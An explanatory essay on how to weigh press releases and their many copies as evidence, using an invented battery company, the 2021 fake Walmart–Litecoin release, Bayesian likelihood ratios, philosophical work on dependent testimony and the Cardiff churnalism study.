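# How language models should weigh press releases and self-interested institutional claims

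## What a press release is and why copies look like confirmation

A press release is a statement that an organisation writes about itself and sends out for publication. Companies, universities, ministries, charities and lobby groups all issue them, usually as finished news stories with a headline, a date and a quotation from somebody senior, so that editors can print them unchanged. Most releases carry at least one interested claim, meaning a claim whose speaker gains if people believe it. Such claims are often true. But hundreds of news sites can reprint the same release, and each copy looks like a separate piece of news. A language model that learns from the web or searches it can therefore encounter one organisation's claim many times and mistake the repetition for confirmation.

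### From a company's website to a model's answer

Suppose an invented company, Tarnbrook Cells, announces that its new home battery keeps 90 percent of its capacity after 5,000 charges. Tarnbrook ran the test itself and nobody has repeated it. The company posts the announcement on its website and pays a release distributor, such as PR Newswire or GlobeNewswire, to send it to news sites. PR Newswire's *Amplify Your News With the Reach, Visibility and Engagement It Deserves* offers clients the chance to tell their story "in your own words—without interpretation from others" through a network of more than 9,000 websites and digital outlets. The firm's editors review over 325,000 releases a year and proofread them for spelling, punctuation, broken links and search-engine tagging. That proofreading would not show whether Tarnbrook's battery lasts as long as the company claims.

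By the next morning, 240 news sites carry the press release, and probably no journalist at any of them chose it. 24-7 Press Release Newswire's *How Press Release Distribution Really Works* (2026) says that the distributor's package guarantees publication on partner sites and that journalists rarely pick up a release. The trade calls this spreading of one text across many sites syndication, a word that also covers the columns and features that newspapers license from one another. According to eReleases' *Press Release Syndication*, other sites copy, index, republish, scrape and cache a release as it spreads.

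A press release distributor sends out text that its customers have written about themselves, whereas a news agency such as Reuters or AP supplies its own reporting for client outlets to reprint. The two are easy to confuse, and their texts often appear side by side. The releases section on the website of the Australian news agency AAP (2026) ran to 2,838 pages in May 2026, with many items credited to PR Newswire. In early June a marketplace for sponsored content announced in *PRNEWS.IO becomes an official Associated Press (AP) partner* (2026) that it could now place clients' releases on the AP News website. Its founder said in the release that the partnership "adds credibility to the stories our clients share". A Chester County news site and a site of the Picayune Item both carried the release in the same words. Distributors promise less than such settings suggest. In the small print under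 *Associated Press (AP) Added to EIN Presswire’s Press Release Distribution Footprint*, Newsmatics provides the content "as is" and without warranty of any kind.

A week later a writer at a trade magazine turns Tarnbrook's release into an article, with a new headline, reordered sentences and no mention of where the figures came from. This is churnalism, news made by reusing press releases or agency copy with little or no added reporting. Researchers at Cardiff University found it common in the British press. *Churnalism Exposed* (Moore, 2011) gives three examples. The hotel chain Travelodge named June the grumpiest month in a 2006 release, then named July in 2010, and The Scotsman, The Independent and a string of local papers reported the finding. A Daily Express article on immigration appeals reused 52 percent of a release from Migration Watch, a group that lobbies against immigration. The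 film director Chris Atkins, working with Moore's organisation, the Media Standards Trust, invented a "chastity garter" that would text a woman's partner if her pulse rose too high. The Daily Mail's website put it on the front page, and the story reached the Times of India and the Chicago Tribune. Moore adds that many releases serve the public interest, and that it would be odd if newspapers ignored announcements of medical breakthroughs or government decisions.

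Finally, someone asks a chatbot how long a Tarnbrook battery lasts. The chatbot's search returns the company's own page, three reprints and the trade article, and it answers that several outlets report 90 percent capacity after 5,000 charges. That accurately describes the five pages, but they all rest on one test in Tarnbrook's laboratory.

### Training text and retrieved documents

One way copies reach a model is through its training text, the mostly web-based writing from which it learns by predicting the next word. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a large sample of such text into 24 formats. The leading example of one format, "News (Org.)", is the press release. Another format covers organisations' "About" pages, which, according to its definition, can look like reference articles but are unverified and may contain self-promotion.

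Developers remove duplicates before training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a typical process. Software first discards identical documents, then looks for documents that share many short runs of words, and usually confirms each match by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one document into the other. This should generally reduce Tarnbrook's 240 reprints to a single document.

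The number of copies can still affect how often a text appears in the training data. *K2-V2* (2025) started from 48.83 billion documents, removed about 17 percent as exact duplicates and kept one document from each group of near-duplicates. It then included each document that had had duplicates several times: three times for 2 to 5 duplicates, five times for up to 100, eight times for 101 to 1,000 and ten times for more. A release with 240 reprints would appear eight times if it passed the quality filters. *FineWeb2* (2025) also repeated documents according to the size of their duplicate group, but it found that both the most-copied text and text with no copies were generally of lower quality, and gave them the lowest weight. Both projects use the copy count as a rough sign of quality, but it is a poor sign for press releases because the organisation behind the claim can buy the copies.

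Repeated passages also survive deduplication. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts repeated lines and sentences in a collection from which near-duplicate documents had already been removed. Lines that occurred only once made up 54.2 percent of the text, and sentences that occurred only once made up 42.9 percent. The most frequent repeats were menus, copyright notices and advertisements, but the rarer ones included quotations and reposted passages. A remark by Tarnbrook's chief executive, quoted in a dozen otherwise different articles, would be a repeat of this kind.

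Rewritten articles are harder to filter out than reprints, and they may teach a model more. Earlier research, reviewed in *FictionalQA* (2025), consistently found that repeating a text in training increases how much of it a model can reproduce. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 36 new documents and compared plain repetition with versions rewritten as blog posts, textbook chapters and questions with answers, keeping the total amount of text equal. In the set-up closest to ordinary training, a mid-sized model answered 34.3 percent of multiple-choice questions about the documents correctly beforehand, 37.2 percent after training on the repeated originals, and 42.3 percent after training on only the rewritten versions. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also found that models trained on varied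 restatements of a fact could apply it to new questions much better than models trained on one repeated sentence. Both experiments measure how well a model learns what a text contains, not whether it treats the content as true, and Lee and colleagues used scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports rather than advertising. Still, a release followed by a few rewritten articles looks like an effective way to get a claim into a model.

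The other route is retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and places them in the model's prompt before it answers. The model can then compare the pages. It may see site names, dates, shared sentences, or a credit line such as the "Original Press Release" at the foot of the PRNEWS.IO text. These are clues to provenance, meaning where a report's information came from and who passed it on. Once training is over, a model can't consult its training documents in this way. But even retrieval gives no direct clue to the origin of the trade magazine's article, because its writer removed the credit line.

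### Similar wording, dependence, separate gathering and truth

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) distinguishes four properties that are easy to confuse: whether two reports use similar words, whether one depends on the other, whether their writers gathered information separately, and whether the claim is true. Here, a report is any article or document that states a claim, and a copy is a report that repeats an earlier one, whether word for word, edited or reworded. Dependence is the extent to which reports share a source of error, ranging from none for independent reports to complete for copies.

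Overlap in wording does not reliably show whether two articles are independent. Metales and colleagues used software to find pairs of articles from different news outlets with matching text, then examined 150 of the pairs. In 27 of them, the stories were unrelated and the match came from standard text such as login pages and paywall notices. Rewording can also hide a shared source. When the same researchers had a language model reword 200 articles while keeping every fact, name and number, the typical new version scored 0.04 for overlap with its original, on a scale where identical texts score 1.

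Two reports can rely on the same source even if neither copied the other. Two newspapers may each write up Tarnbrook's release without having seen the other's article. Comparing the articles would turn up no borrowing, but if Tarnbrook's test was faulty, both are wrong for the same reason. A report that depends on the release can still contain new information. A reporter might start from the release and then phone two installers who have taken worn-out Tarnbrook batteries back from customers. What the installers say is new evidence. If they praised the battery, it would be corroboration, which is support for a claim from a report whose writer gathered the information separately.

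Reports can be wrong even when their evidence was gathered separately. Suppose two consumer magazines each buy a battery, charge it 5,000 times in a heated laboratory, and measure 90 percent. After as many charges in an unheated garage, where most customers keep it, the battery is down to 60 percent. As Metales and colleagues put it, "ten independent reports can repeat the same error". Tarnbrook's claim could also be true even if nobody outside the company ever checked it. The 240 reprints would then be copies of a true statement, but still only one piece of evidence.

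### Odds, likelihood ratios and calibration

To judge how much the release should change their mind, a reader who has seen nothing else can start from the prior probability, which is how likely the claim was before the evidence came in. If one in five comparable batteries keeps 90 percent of its capacity after 5,000 charges, the prior is 20 percent. The same prior can be written as odds of 1 to 4, which compare the chance that the claim is true with the chance that it is false.

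The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence: how much more probable it is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a company whose battery met the mark would announce it nine times out of ten, and that a company whose battery fell short would make the same announcement three times out of ten, out of optimism, a flattering choice of test or plain dishonesty. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3. Bayes' rule gives the update:

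new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a probability of 3/7, or about 43 percent. The release has more than doubled the claim's probability, but the claim is still more likely to be false than true.

These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on the three in ten. If Tarnbrook would have published the claim whatever its tests showed, the ratio is 1 and the reader has learned nothing about the battery. If fear of lawsuits kept false announcements down to three in a hundred, the ratio would be 30 and the probability about 88 percent. A company's admission that its battery catches fire could have an even higher ratio, because few companies would say so if it were untrue.

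A reader who gets these judgements right over many claims is well calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence matches how often they are right. If a well-calibrated model gives each of a hundred claims a 43 percent chance of being true, about 43 of them will be true. Distrusting every corporate claim leads to poor calibration, as does believing every one. If a model gave each claim a 5 percent chance and half turned out to be true, its estimates would be far too low.

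A model should consider a speaker's interest separately from how often the claim has been copied. Interest changes the likelihood ratio of a single release, mostly by changing how often the speaker would make the claim if it were false. Whether other pages are copies affects how many times a reader should multiply by that ratio. Tarnbrook's partner sites would have run the text whether or not the battery works, so each reprint has a ratio of about 1 and the odds stay at 3 to 4. A reader who multiplied by 3 for every page would soon be almost certain that the battery works. Copying matters even when the speaker has nothing to gain, since a weather office has still made only one forecast when 240 sites reprint it. A company's boast on its own website needs discounting even if nobody copies it.

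## The Walmart–Litecoin hoax: what ten copies of one release are worth

On the morning of 13 September 2021, Reuters, CNBC and several other news organisations reported that Walmart would let shoppers pay in Litecoin, a cryptocurrency. They all relied on one press release, which Walmart had not written. The hoax was over within about an hour. It is a good example of how much evidence copies of a release add, because the claim was plainly false and all the reports had the same source.

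### How the false release spread

Somebody opened an account with the release distributor GlobeNewswire under the name "Walmart, Inc.", using an email domain that added "-corp" to the company's name. According to CoinDesk's *How Media Fell for a Lucrative Lie About Walmart* (2021), a squatter owned the domain and the account had never posted a release. At 9:30 a.m. New York time, GlobeNewswire published the account's release under the headline "Walmart Announces Major Partnership With Litecoin (LTC)". The release promised a "Pay with Litecoin" option in all of Walmart's online stores from 1 October and included invented quotations from Walmart's chief executive, Doug McMillon, and Litecoin's creator, Charlie Lee.

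The story was not absurd, since Walmart had recently advertised a job developing its digital currency strategy, as Case and Hajric (2021) reported for Bloomberg. But there were warning signs. The Block's *Walmart has not partnered with Litecoin, despite reports* (2021) noted that the release was missing from Walmart's press site, that it lacked the legal disclaimer listed companies often include, and that the email domain dated only from late August. Morris (2021), in *Cryptos crash after Walmart says it doesn’t plan to start accepting Litecoin*, added that the release referred to a website that did not work.

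Twitter accounts that post headlines picked up the news first, then Reuters and CNBC. The cryptocurrency sites CoinDesk and Decrypt also ran it. Reuters used the headline "Walmart to accept Litecoin payments", according to Mediaite's *CNBC, Reuters Duped by Fake Story About Walmart Accepting Litecoin* (2021), while two CNBC presenters wondered on air how anyone would pay at Walmart with Litecoin. They seem to have doubted the plan rather than who had announced it. investingLive's *Fake press release issued via globalnewswires and tweeted out by Litecoin* (2021) reproduces the release below a notice to disregard it.

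The most misleading copy was a tweet from the official Litecoin account. The release quoted the leadership of the Litecoin Foundation, so readers could reasonably take the tweet as confirmation from the other party to the deal. Lee told CoinDesk that the person on duty had seen the release on GlobeNewswire, "got excited" and shared it while Lee was asleep, then deleted the tweet ten minutes later. The tweet was based on the release itself, so it lacked the strong corroborating value of a statement from somebody who had negotiated with Walmart.

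Litecoin rose 33 percent, from $173.77 at 9:13, before the release appeared, to $230.72 by 9:45. Morris reports that it had lost most of the gain by 10:22. CoinDesk reported a slightly higher peak of $233.44 and a fall below $180 within another 45 minutes. Anyone who bought at that peak and sold at $180 lost 23 percent.

The security company Bitdefender reports that CNBC discovered the hoax when it asked Walmart's press team for comment. Walmart denied the story within an hour of the release. At 10:22 CoinDesk (2021) added a note to its story, admitting that an earlier version had taken the release "at face value". GlobeNewswire removed the release at about 11:15. It also issued a notice telling readers to disregard the release, which Walmart (2021) cited in a statement saying that it had no relationship with Litecoin.

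### Ten reports and one likelihood ratio

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a reader initially sees a 1 percent chance that Walmart is about to accept Litecoin, or odds of 1 to 99. Suppose also that a release like this one is 20 times as likely to appear if the partnership is real as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by 20 gives 20 to 99, a probability of 20/119, or about 17 percent.

The reader then finds the release on ten sites that post whatever GlobeNewswire sends them. Each page has a ratio of about 1, like the reprints of Tarnbrook's battery release, so the probability should stay at 17 percent. A reader who treated every page as a separate source with a ratio of 20 would reach 80 percent after two pages and 99 percent after three. After ten, the odds would be 20¹⁰ to 99, or about 100 billion to 1.

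A reader that morning may have had reason to use a ratio well above 20. Case and Hajric note that GlobeNewswire's operator, Intrado, distributes 200,000 releases a year, and GlobeNewswire said that nothing like this had happened before. If forgeries are that rare, a reader who missed the odd email domain could reasonably have believed the release. With a ratio of 1,000, the first page would have raised the reader's confidence from 1 percent to 91 percent, and the other nine would still have added nothing.

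Many dependent reports are not exact copies, and they can be worth something between one source and many. There is a standard formula for reports that estimate a quantity, which Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, credit to Clemen and Winkler. It assumes that the errors of k sources follow a normal distribution, with the same variance for each source and the same correlation, ρ, between any two. Then:

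effective number of independent sources = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0, an error in one source gives no hint about errors in the others, so k sources count as k, but when ρ is 1 they all make the same error and count as one. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging n independent estimates, each with error variance σ², reduces the variance to σ²/n. If the errors are correlated, the average of k estimates has variance σ²[1 + (k − 1)ρ]/k, because the shared part of the error does not cancel out. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for n gives the effective number of sources.

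Suppose ten analysts estimate how many Walmart shoppers would pay in Litecoin, all using the same small survey, so that the correlation between their estimates, ρ, is 0.9. Together they are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.9) = 10 / 9.1, or about 1.1 independent analysts. Hiring more would hardly help, since the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.11. Two analysts with separate surveys would be worth more than a thousand who shared one. If ρ were only 0.1, the original ten would be worth 5.3.

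Whether Walmart has a deal is a yes-or-no question, so the formula is only a rough guide to the hoax. Raising the likelihood ratio of 20 to the power of 1.1 gives about 27, which would put the reader's probability of a deal at 21 percent instead of 17. For yes-or-no reports, the equivalent number of independent reports also depends on how reliable each report is. In one case that Shao and colleagues calculated for a test of language models, each report is right 65 percent of the time. Three agreeing reports with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 1.27 independent ones in that case, slightly less than the 1.36 the formula gives.

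### What one call to Walmart would have added

Suppose, again for illustration, that Walmart's press office answers 95 in 100 questions of this kind correctly, gets one wrong and doesn't respond to the other four. A denial is then 95 times as likely if there is no partnership as if there is one. The reader's odds of a partnership were 20 to 99, and a denial would cut them to 20 to 9,405, a probability of about 0.2 percent. A confirmation would have raised them to 1,900 to 99, or about 95 percent.

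A call to Walmart's press office is so valuable because the office can find out whether a partnership exists without reading GlobeNewswire. A reporter would need to get the number from somewhere other than the release. The release gave an email address for a supposed Walmart press contact, and CoinDesk reports that a message to it bounced, but a better-prepared hoaxer could have replied and confirmed the story.

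Ten outlets that each phoned the press office would also have had only one source between them. The extra calls would protect against a reporter mishearing the answer, but not against a misinformed press officer. A call would be less useful for checking a company's claim about its own product, because the company's interest matters much more there. If a reporter phoned Tarnbrook about its battery, the company would probably just repeat its laboratory result.

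### Whether a republisher adds evidence

The ten sites in the example post everything they receive, but an editor who rejects false releases more often than true ones adds evidence. If the editor publishes 60 percent of true releases and 20 percent of false ones, publication has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the reader's probability that a release is true from 17 to 38 percent. A site that posts a random 40 percent adds no more evidence than one that posts everything. An outlet that picks releases for their surprise value could have a ratio below 1 if false releases tend to be more surprising than true ones.

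The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out the general rule. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked whether a layperson should side with whichever camp has more experts, and imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. If X is the guru, Y a follower and H the claim, the likelihood ratio for the two of them believing H is a product of two fractions:

[P(X believes H, if H is true) / P(X believes H, if H is false)] × [P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) / P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)]

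A blind follower always agrees with the guru, so both probabilities in the second fraction are 1 and the follower adds nothing. A follower who agrees 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". A follower adds evidence only by being more likely to agree when the guru is right. This could happen because the follower has separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or examines the guru's reasons and is prepared to reject them.

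Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) denies that non-independent opinions are always worthless in this way. It argues that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unconvincing, and it discusses what follows for how people should treat rumours. One argument for this view is that followers choose whom to follow. If they are good at picking reliable leaders, a large following is some evidence that the leader is reliable, even if no follower ever checks a given belief.

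Jennifer Lackey made a related argument in 2013, which Barnett's *Belief Dependence* (2019) explains with a story about cheating in a logic exam. A student who is stuck looks at three neighbours' papers. Anna has one answer, while Beth and Chad have the opposite one, but Chad copied his from Beth. Lackey argues that Chad's agreement counts for something if he double-checked Beth's answer or first satisfied himself that she was good at logic. If he simply parroted her, it counts for nothing, but Lackey attributes this to Chad's irrationality, which means he is no longer the equal of Anna and Beth. She concludes that we don't need a general rule against counting dependent opinions.

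Lackey also considers partial dependence. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt illustrate it with two specialists who separately read a new book in their field and accept its claim. A layperson who hears from both has more reason to believe the claim than one who hears from only one of them, because each specialist has judged the book with their own expertise. The same would apply to two battery engineers who each read Tarnbrook's release and find the figures plausible.

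Barnett replies that the rule is still necessary, and offers a case without copying or irrationality. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by their head movements, while millions of other people judge it by their strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. Dawn says a passing chicken is female, and the millions say it is male. The size of the majority shouldn't count, because anyone who knew what one of its members thought could have predicted what the rest would think. Barnett therefore proposes that one opinion depends completely on another when an observer who learns the second can predict the first with certainty. This test works for sites that post everything, but not for a site that posts a random 40 percent, which is unpredictable and still adds nothing, so Goldman's test is better for press releases.

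Goldman's formula can also account for Lackey's examples. If Chad double-checks, he is more likely to agree with Beth when she is right, so the second fraction is above 1. Vetting the source can have the same effect. A false release is more likely than a true one to have come through a careless distributor, so an editor who takes copy only from careful distributors is less likely to run a false release than a true one. The objections are a good reason not to assume that every repeater is undiscriminating, but an undiscriminating repeater still adds no weight.

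On the morning of the hoax, readers would have had trouble telling which kind they were reading. The Associated Press automatically distributes some of GlobeNewswire's releases, which CoinDesk took as a sign of how much AP trusts the service. That trust is evidence about GlobeNewswire in general and did not come from examining the Litecoin release, so a reader who already considers GlobeNewswire reputable should not count it again with each new release. Reuters and CNBC are harder to weigh, because their journalists do normally check claims. It would have been reasonable to give the first of their stories a likelihood ratio of 3 or 5, but not to multiply by the same number again for each further outlet, because newsrooms racing to be first are likely to skip the same check. CoinDesk admitted that it had given in to the pressure to publish quickly.

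### How people weigh dependent reports

When many reports repeat one source, people get an impression of wide agreement that psychologists call the "illusion of consensus." Economists study a broader mistake, correlation neglect, in which people treat related pieces of information as if they were independent.

*Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier experiments. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) had participants read news articles supporting a claim, for instance that a new tax policy would boost economic growth. Some participants saw a different expert in every article and others saw the same expert each time. Both groups became more confident in the claim than participants who saw no consensus, and there was no sign that people gave the different experts more weight. In a later experiment by Alister and colleagues,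 different experts were slightly more persuasive on average, but only 23 percent of participants consistently preferred them. Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) found an advantage for different sources only when they strongly emphasised that the sources were independent.

Some participants in these studies explained that an expert whom so many articles cited must be especially credible. Like the argument about followers choosing their leader, this would be reasonable if each journalist had looked for the best expert available, but not if they all took the name from one press release. Connor Desai and colleagues give a real example from a 2018 study of 45 blogs that deny climate science, 80 percent of which cited a single blog about polar bears. Its author had no original research or peer-reviewed publications on the subject.

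Most of the earlier experiments used only three or four repetitions. Connor Desai and colleagues tested more, showing people up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops. Every post came from a different news outlet. One group saw a new expert in each post, and the other saw the same expert in reworded posts. Participants first read one post on each side, then three batches of three supporting posts, and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each step.

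The first batch raised confidence in both groups. Confidence then kept rising among people who saw new experts but levelled off among those who saw the same one. The first experiment, with 132 participants, gave moderate evidence for this difference. A second, with 146 participants and posts against the crops, gave stronger evidence. So people can discount repetition, but here they did so only after several repetitions.

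The participants had more help spotting the repetition than most news readers get, because every post named its expert. The researchers also excluded people whose answers to a memory test suggested that they had lost track of who was cited. A rewritten release, like the trade magazine's article on Tarnbrook, doesn't show readers that it repeats another source.

Knowing that independence matters doesn't guarantee that people will give independent reports more weight, either. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to act as insurance investigators after a warehouse fire. An expert named Eric reported arson. Given a choice between hearing next from Robert, who had read Eric's report, and Jimmy, who had not, participants generally preferred Jimmy. But when they all read both reports, Jimmy's changed their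 estimate of the probability of arson no more than Robert's did. Madsen and colleagues think the design may be partly responsible, since participants had to imagine, while judging Jimmy's report, that they had never seen Robert's.

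## The Cardiff study: how much British news came from publicity

Forged releases like the Litecoin one are rare, but plenty of news comes from genuine ones. The best-known attempt to measure how much is a Cardiff University study that the journalist Nick Davies commissioned for his 2008 book *Flat Earth News*. People often misquote its two famous figures, 80 percent and 12 percent.

### How the researchers traced a story

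Lewis, Williams and colleagues, in *The Quality and Independence of British Journalism*, examined every domestic news item in the Guardian, the Independent, The Times, the Daily Telegraph and the Daily Mail during one week in March 2006 and one in April. About a quarter of the 2,207 items were short news-in-brief pieces. The researchers also examined 402 items from the BBC and ITV evening news and two BBC radio programmes. They chose the top end of British journalism because they expected to find the least recycled material there.

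For each item, the Cardiff researchers searched for publicity, agency copy or earlier coverage of the same story, and judged how much of the item came from these sources. Davies writes in *Churnalism has taken the place of what we should be doing* that the Guardian's newsdesk helped them capture the material that reached reporters during those weeks. Where the origin was still unclear, they interviewed reporters and worked backwards to find it.

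The Cardiff study counted press conferences, publicity stunts and official statements as publicity, along with press releases. So a police statement about a murder counted, as did a drug company's announcement of a hay fever vaccine, although the drug company has far more to gain if readers believe its announcement. Businesses produced 38 percent of the publicity that newspapers used, public bodies such as the police and universities 23 percent, government 21 percent, and charities and campaign groups 11 percent.

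Some publicity can't be traced. The publicist Mark Borkowski told the researchers that his firm had promoted a television presenter by arranging a few interviews and passing soundbites to chosen journalists. The researchers therefore put items that looked like publicity but had no traceable source in a separate category.

One story shows how the researchers could trace copying between news organisations. In April 2006 a parliamentary committee issued a release about overpaid tax credits. The Press Association (PA), Britain's main domestic news agency, wrote it up but gave the wrong year for a payment of £15.8 billion, and the Daily Express printed the same mistake the next day. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared fact, because two reporters who had each read the release would both have the right figure but would be unlikely to make the same mistake.

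### What the 19, 80 and 12 percent measure

The researchers sorted the newspaper items by their use of publicity, then by their use of agency copy and other media, and finally by their use of either. The results, in percent, were:

| How much of the item came from this material | Publicity | Agency copy and other media | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 10 | 30 | 38 |
| Most of it | 9 | 19 | 22 |
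| A mix with other information | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| A smaller part | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Unclear, or suspected but not found | 13 | – | 8 |
| Agency covered the story, but the paper didn't use its copy | – | 5 | – |
| No sign of it | 46 | 25 | 12 |

In the first column, 19 percent of newspaper items came wholly or mainly from publicity, and 41 percent contained at least some publicity that the researchers could verify. The researchers suspected publicity in another 13 percent, which brings the total to 54 percent. Davies describes all 54 percent as containing "clear signs of PR input", which is too strong for the 13 percent where publicity was only suspected.

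The 80 percent figure comes from the third column and counts every item containing any publicity, agency copy or material from other media. Only 60 percent of items relied wholly or mainly on such material. The Independent's *Hard truths for the trade in 'Flat Earth News'* reported that 80 percent of the stories "consisted of agency or PR copy", which describes stories containing only some of this material as if they contained nothing else. The London Review of Books' review of the book, also titled *Flat Earth News*, gives the correct breakdown.

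Even when quoted correctly, the 80 percent figure combines copying with reliance on self-interested sources, since it counts a PA reporter's account of a trial the same way as a company's press release. The 19 percent figure is the better guide to how often an interested party supplied most of a story. The two problems overlap. Of the 259 items that came entirely from publicity, 47 percent closely matched agency copy, so a newspaper could pass on a press release that its own staff had never seen.

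The study also has two different figures of 12 percent. One is the share of newspaper items with no sign of publicity, agency copy or material from other media. The other comes from a much smaller group of 112 articles built on specific factual claims. Writers corroborated the claim thoroughly in 12 percent of those, or about 13 articles, briefly in 18 percent, and not at all in 70 percent. Davies concludes from this that British journalists check "only something like 12 per cent of our facts", which is a broad claim to base on so few articles.

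The researchers also looked for corroboration that a reader could see, so they would have missed cases where a reporter phoned a ministry, confirmed a figure and printed it unchanged. They surveyed 42 journalists, and 34 said that reporters check publicity material always or more often than not. Journalists have an interest in saying so, but the true rate of checking is probably above 12 percent.

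Broadcasters used publicity about as often as newspapers but relied on it less. Seventeen percent of their items came wholly or mainly from publicity, and another 21 percent used it to a smaller extent. When an online finance company promoted research claiming that young people were becoming impatient, newspapers reproduced it fairly uncritically, but BBC radio's Today programme invited a psychologist, who criticised both the findings and the use of hasty research for publicity.

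### Why newsrooms reuse material

The Cardiff team's main explanation is workload. The average daily paper grew from 14.6 pages of editorial content in 1985 to 41 in 2006, while the number of editorial staff stayed roughly level. In a later article, *Four rumours and an explanation*, Lewis, Williams and Franklin (2008) argue that publishers needed the extra news to stay profitable as circulation and revenue fell. The staffing figures are rough because they leave out freelancers, as Davies acknowledges, and some companies did not report them every year.

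The journalists' accounts fit this explanation. They wrote 4.5 stories a day on average. PA's industry correspondent wrote about ten, up from no more than three 25 years earlier, and usually spent no more than an hour on each. The supply of publicity had also grown and improved. The health editor of The Times received hundreds of releases a day, and health was the subject most dependent on publicity, with 37 percent of health stories coming entirely or mostly from it.

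Reporters also trusted agency copy more than press releases, even when the agency had only reworded a release. For example, an insurance company's releases about adult children moving back in with their parents became a PA story in which every quotation and all but one fact came from the company.

These findings don't show that newspapers were using more publicity than before, because the researchers traced stories only in 2006. Of the 42 journalists, 38 thought that publicity's role had grown, but they were relying on memory. The best evidence on change over time comes from the Netherlands and shows no increase.

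### Why later counts disagree

*Subsidizing the news?* (2018) tracked how Dutch newspapers and the national news agency used 4,455 press releases from companies and non-governmental organisations over ten years. Releases had prompted one in ten newspaper articles and a slightly higher share of agency articles. Neither the newspapers nor the agency routinely copied releases, and their reliance on them remained stable.

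The Dutch figure of one in ten is much lower than Cardiff's 41 percent, but the two studies counted different things. As Nicholls (2019) points out in *Detecting Textual Reuse in News Stories, At Scale*, the Dutch figure covers only articles that mention the sampled organisations. It also covers only releases from those organisations, which excludes the police and government statements that were a large part of Cardiff's publicity. The Dutch researchers also looked at whether a release had prompted the article, but a story can start with a release and contain mostly new reporting, or start elsewhere and borrow two paragraphs from one. They used software to compare texts, whereas the Cardiff team read them and could recognise a reworded release.

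Dutch journalists copied mostly from their news agency. In *The agency makes the (online) news world go round*, Boumans, Trilling and colleagues attributed up to 75 percent of online news articles to agency copy, much of it unedited.

Nicholls tested British and American news with software that looks for identical runs of five or seven words. He compared more than 160,000 articles, published by leading outlets over a month in 2017, with over 24,000 releases from PR Newswire. He found little recycling of releases, and he found less agency copy than earlier studies did, most of it openly credited. He considers the agency result robust but is less sure about the releases. His collection lacked any release that reached newspapers by another route, and the software would have treated the first article to use such a release as the original. He also quotes, from earlier research, the head of a small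 publicity agency who had stopped sending out releases and instead put the news copy in emails to journalists.

The French and Greek studies measured the reuse of any text, whoever wrote it, so their figures don't estimate how much news comes from press releases. In *The Production of Information in an Online World*, Cagé, Hervé and Viaud (2020) collected everything that French news media published online in 2013 and found that a quarter of stories were reproduced by another outlet within four minutes. An earlier version with the same title (2017) put the original share of online content at 32.6 percent, though original content made up 57.8 percent of what people consumed. Nicholls cites a still earlier version, in which on average 39 percent of the text was not original. Because the results differ between versions, it is important to name the version when quoting the study. Nicholls also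 reports a Greek study by Saridou, Spyridou and Veglis (2017), in which 56 percent of articles contained at least 40 percent reused text. The plagiarism software in the Greek study did not reliably show who had published first.

The most alarming result comes from South Africa, but it rests on the narrowest evidence. Research Professional News' *Study says ‘churnalism’ could overstate research findings and exacerbate public mistrust* reports that researchers at Stellenbosch University compared 40 releases from four universities with 40 articles based on them. Half the articles had copied more than 50 percent of their text from the release, and only one took a critical approach. Because the researchers selected articles that were based on releases, their result shows what happens when a newspaper uses a university's release, but can't show how often newspapers do so. One of the researchers,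 Marina Joubert, blames a shortage of science writers and increasingly skilled university press offices.

Recent counts mostly measure copying between news organisations. Metales and colleagues labelled the 150 matching pairs of articles described earlier and found that 52 shared a news-agency story and only 8 shared a press release. *Rewrite the News* (2026) traced sentences that the Slovenian news agency STA had taken from foreign agencies. The copied sentences were concentrated in the middle of articles, and STA seldom began a story with a foreign agency's opening, so comparing only first paragraphs would miss most of the reuse.

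There seems to be no good count yet of sites that rewrite releases by machine. The closest is *Developing Story* (2024), which searched a public collection of chatbot conversations for those in which journalists were working, then matched the results to published articles from two news agencies. Journalists had pasted in a press release 30 times at one agency and 4 times at the other. This shows that the practice exists, but a sample of two agencies whose staff happened to use a logged chatbot can't show how common it is. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers up to 537,413 corporate releases, but it looks for machine help in writing the releases, not in rewriting them as news. If a company drafts its release with one language model and a news site rewrites it with another, a count based on matching words would probably find very little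 overlap.

### Which releases editors take up and what they add

Editors ignore most releases. Schafraad, in *Reconsidering churnalism*, followed 823 releases that 30 large Dutch companies issued in 2012. The news outlets in the study covered 220 of these releases (27 percent), in 784 articles. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected about 72,000 releases that 17 outlets such as the Wall Street Journal and CNBC had covered and 195,000 that they had not. Politicians also get only a few of the messages they send out on a given day into the news, according to *It's a Matter of Timing* (Ketelaars and Sevenans, 2020), a study of more than 200 Belgian politicians.

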